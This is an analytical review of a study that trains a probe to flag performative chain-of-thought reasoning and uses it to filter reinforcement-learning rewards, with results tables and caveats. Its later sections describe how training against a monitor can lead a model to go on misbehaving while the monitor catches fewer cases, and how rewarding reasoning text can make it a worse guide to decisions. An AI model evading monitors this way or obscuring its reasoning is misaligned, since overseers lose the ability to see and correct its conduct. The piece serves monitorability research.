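They first made a model answer after every step of its reasoning. The first step that yielded the correct answer was the commitment point, and they counted every later step as performative. They then trained an attention probe to recognise the performative steps from hidden states, and froze both the probe and a copy of the original model.

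During reinforcement learning, the model in training wrote eight responses to each problem. The frozen copy read each response, and the probe scored the copy's hidden states. If r is the usual reward for a correct answer, p̄ the average probe score and τ a cutoff, the filtered reward is

r′ = r if p̄ < τ, and 0 otherwise

The filter also kept rejected responses from contributing directly to the update. The table compares models trained without and with the filter. The second column gives the share of responses that the probe flagged afterwards, except for tool calls, where it gives the average share of planning blocks within a response.

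| Task | Flagged as performative | Accuracy | Change in length |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 0.6% → 0% | 77.8% → 83.0% | −19% |
| Programming | 26.7% → 7.6% | 21.4% → 18.3% | −4% |
| Tool calls | 52.7% → 46.8% | 52.9% → 55.9% | −18% |
| MMLU-Redux | 1.6% → 0.8% | 62.4% → 62.4% | +5% |

Parekh and Goyal report reductions of 11 to 100%, but the 100% reduction was from three responses to none, and on MMLU-Redux the number fell from eight to four. The programming result is the convincing one. Much of what disappeared was repetition, such as a finished solution that started again under the heading "Explanation". A GPT-4.1 judge that did not see the probe's scores rated 73% of the filtered model's responses faithful, compared with 49% without the filter. Simply penalising length raised the flagged share to 37.4%.

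The size of the reduction depends on the cutoff for flagging a response, which was a probe score of 0.9. With a cutoff of 0.05, the flagged share in programming fell only from 48.9% to 40.5%. The effect on accuracy is also less clear than the study's main table suggests. For programming, that table gives the best score during training, which was 30% without the filter and 37% with it. The figures above come from the final models, which solved 28 of the 131 test problems without the filter and 24 with it. Parekh and Goyal trained only one model per condition, so some of these differences may be chance.

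The method should help an overseer learn the conclusion sooner, because less text follows it, but it does little to show why the model reached that conclusion. It also misses some performative reasoning, because the commitment point depends on the correct answer. If a model takes a wrong answer from a hint and justifies it for a thousand words, no step yields the correct answer, so the labelling treats none of those words as performative.

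### When the detector becomes the target

Using a detector in training can make it less reliable. If false alarms are ignored, then

share flagged = (how often the behaviour occurs) × (how often the detector catches it)

Suppose a model behaves badly in 20% of runs and a monitor catches 90% of those, so it flags 18% of all runs. After training that penalises flagged runs, the monitor flags 1.8%. The model may now behave badly in only 2% of runs, or it may behave badly as often as before while the monitor catches only 9% of the bad runs. The flag rate alone doesn't show which has happened.

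Korbak and colleagues warn that rewarding a model's reasoning for particular qualities, even for being short or inoffensive, could make the text a worse guide to how the model decides. Rewarding only the final answer can have a milder effect of the same kind, because the same weights produce the answer and the reasoning. Korbak and colleagues don't reject all training that rewards the reasoning, since it might also teach models to reason more safely.

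*Drop the Act* partly protects its probe by having it read the hidden states of a frozen copy of the model. The model in training can't lower its probe score by rearranging its own hidden states, only by changing what it writes. This protects the probe better than the penalty Esakkiraja and colleagues proposed for early tool decisions would, if that penalty were based on the hidden states of the model in training. But training now puts pressure on the reasoning text, which is what a monitor reads.

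Parekh and Goyal checked for this problem by forcing new answers from programming responses and testing whether the original probe could still identify the performative steps. Its AUC was 1.000 before, during and after training. This is encouraging, but the check may have used easier cases, since the probe had scored only 0.928 on held-out text from the original model. The check also tests only whether the probe still recognises performative steps, so a monitor looking for hints or bad intent would need its own check.

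The safest arrangement is to keep at least one probe or monitor out of training and use it only for testing. OpenAI has released a set of monitorability tests and added results to the system cards of models from o3 to GPT-5.4, so readers can see whether newer models are becoming harder to monitor. If a developer repeatedly chose models by their scores on such tests, that would create some pressure toward models that score well without being easier to monitor, though far less than rewarding every response would.
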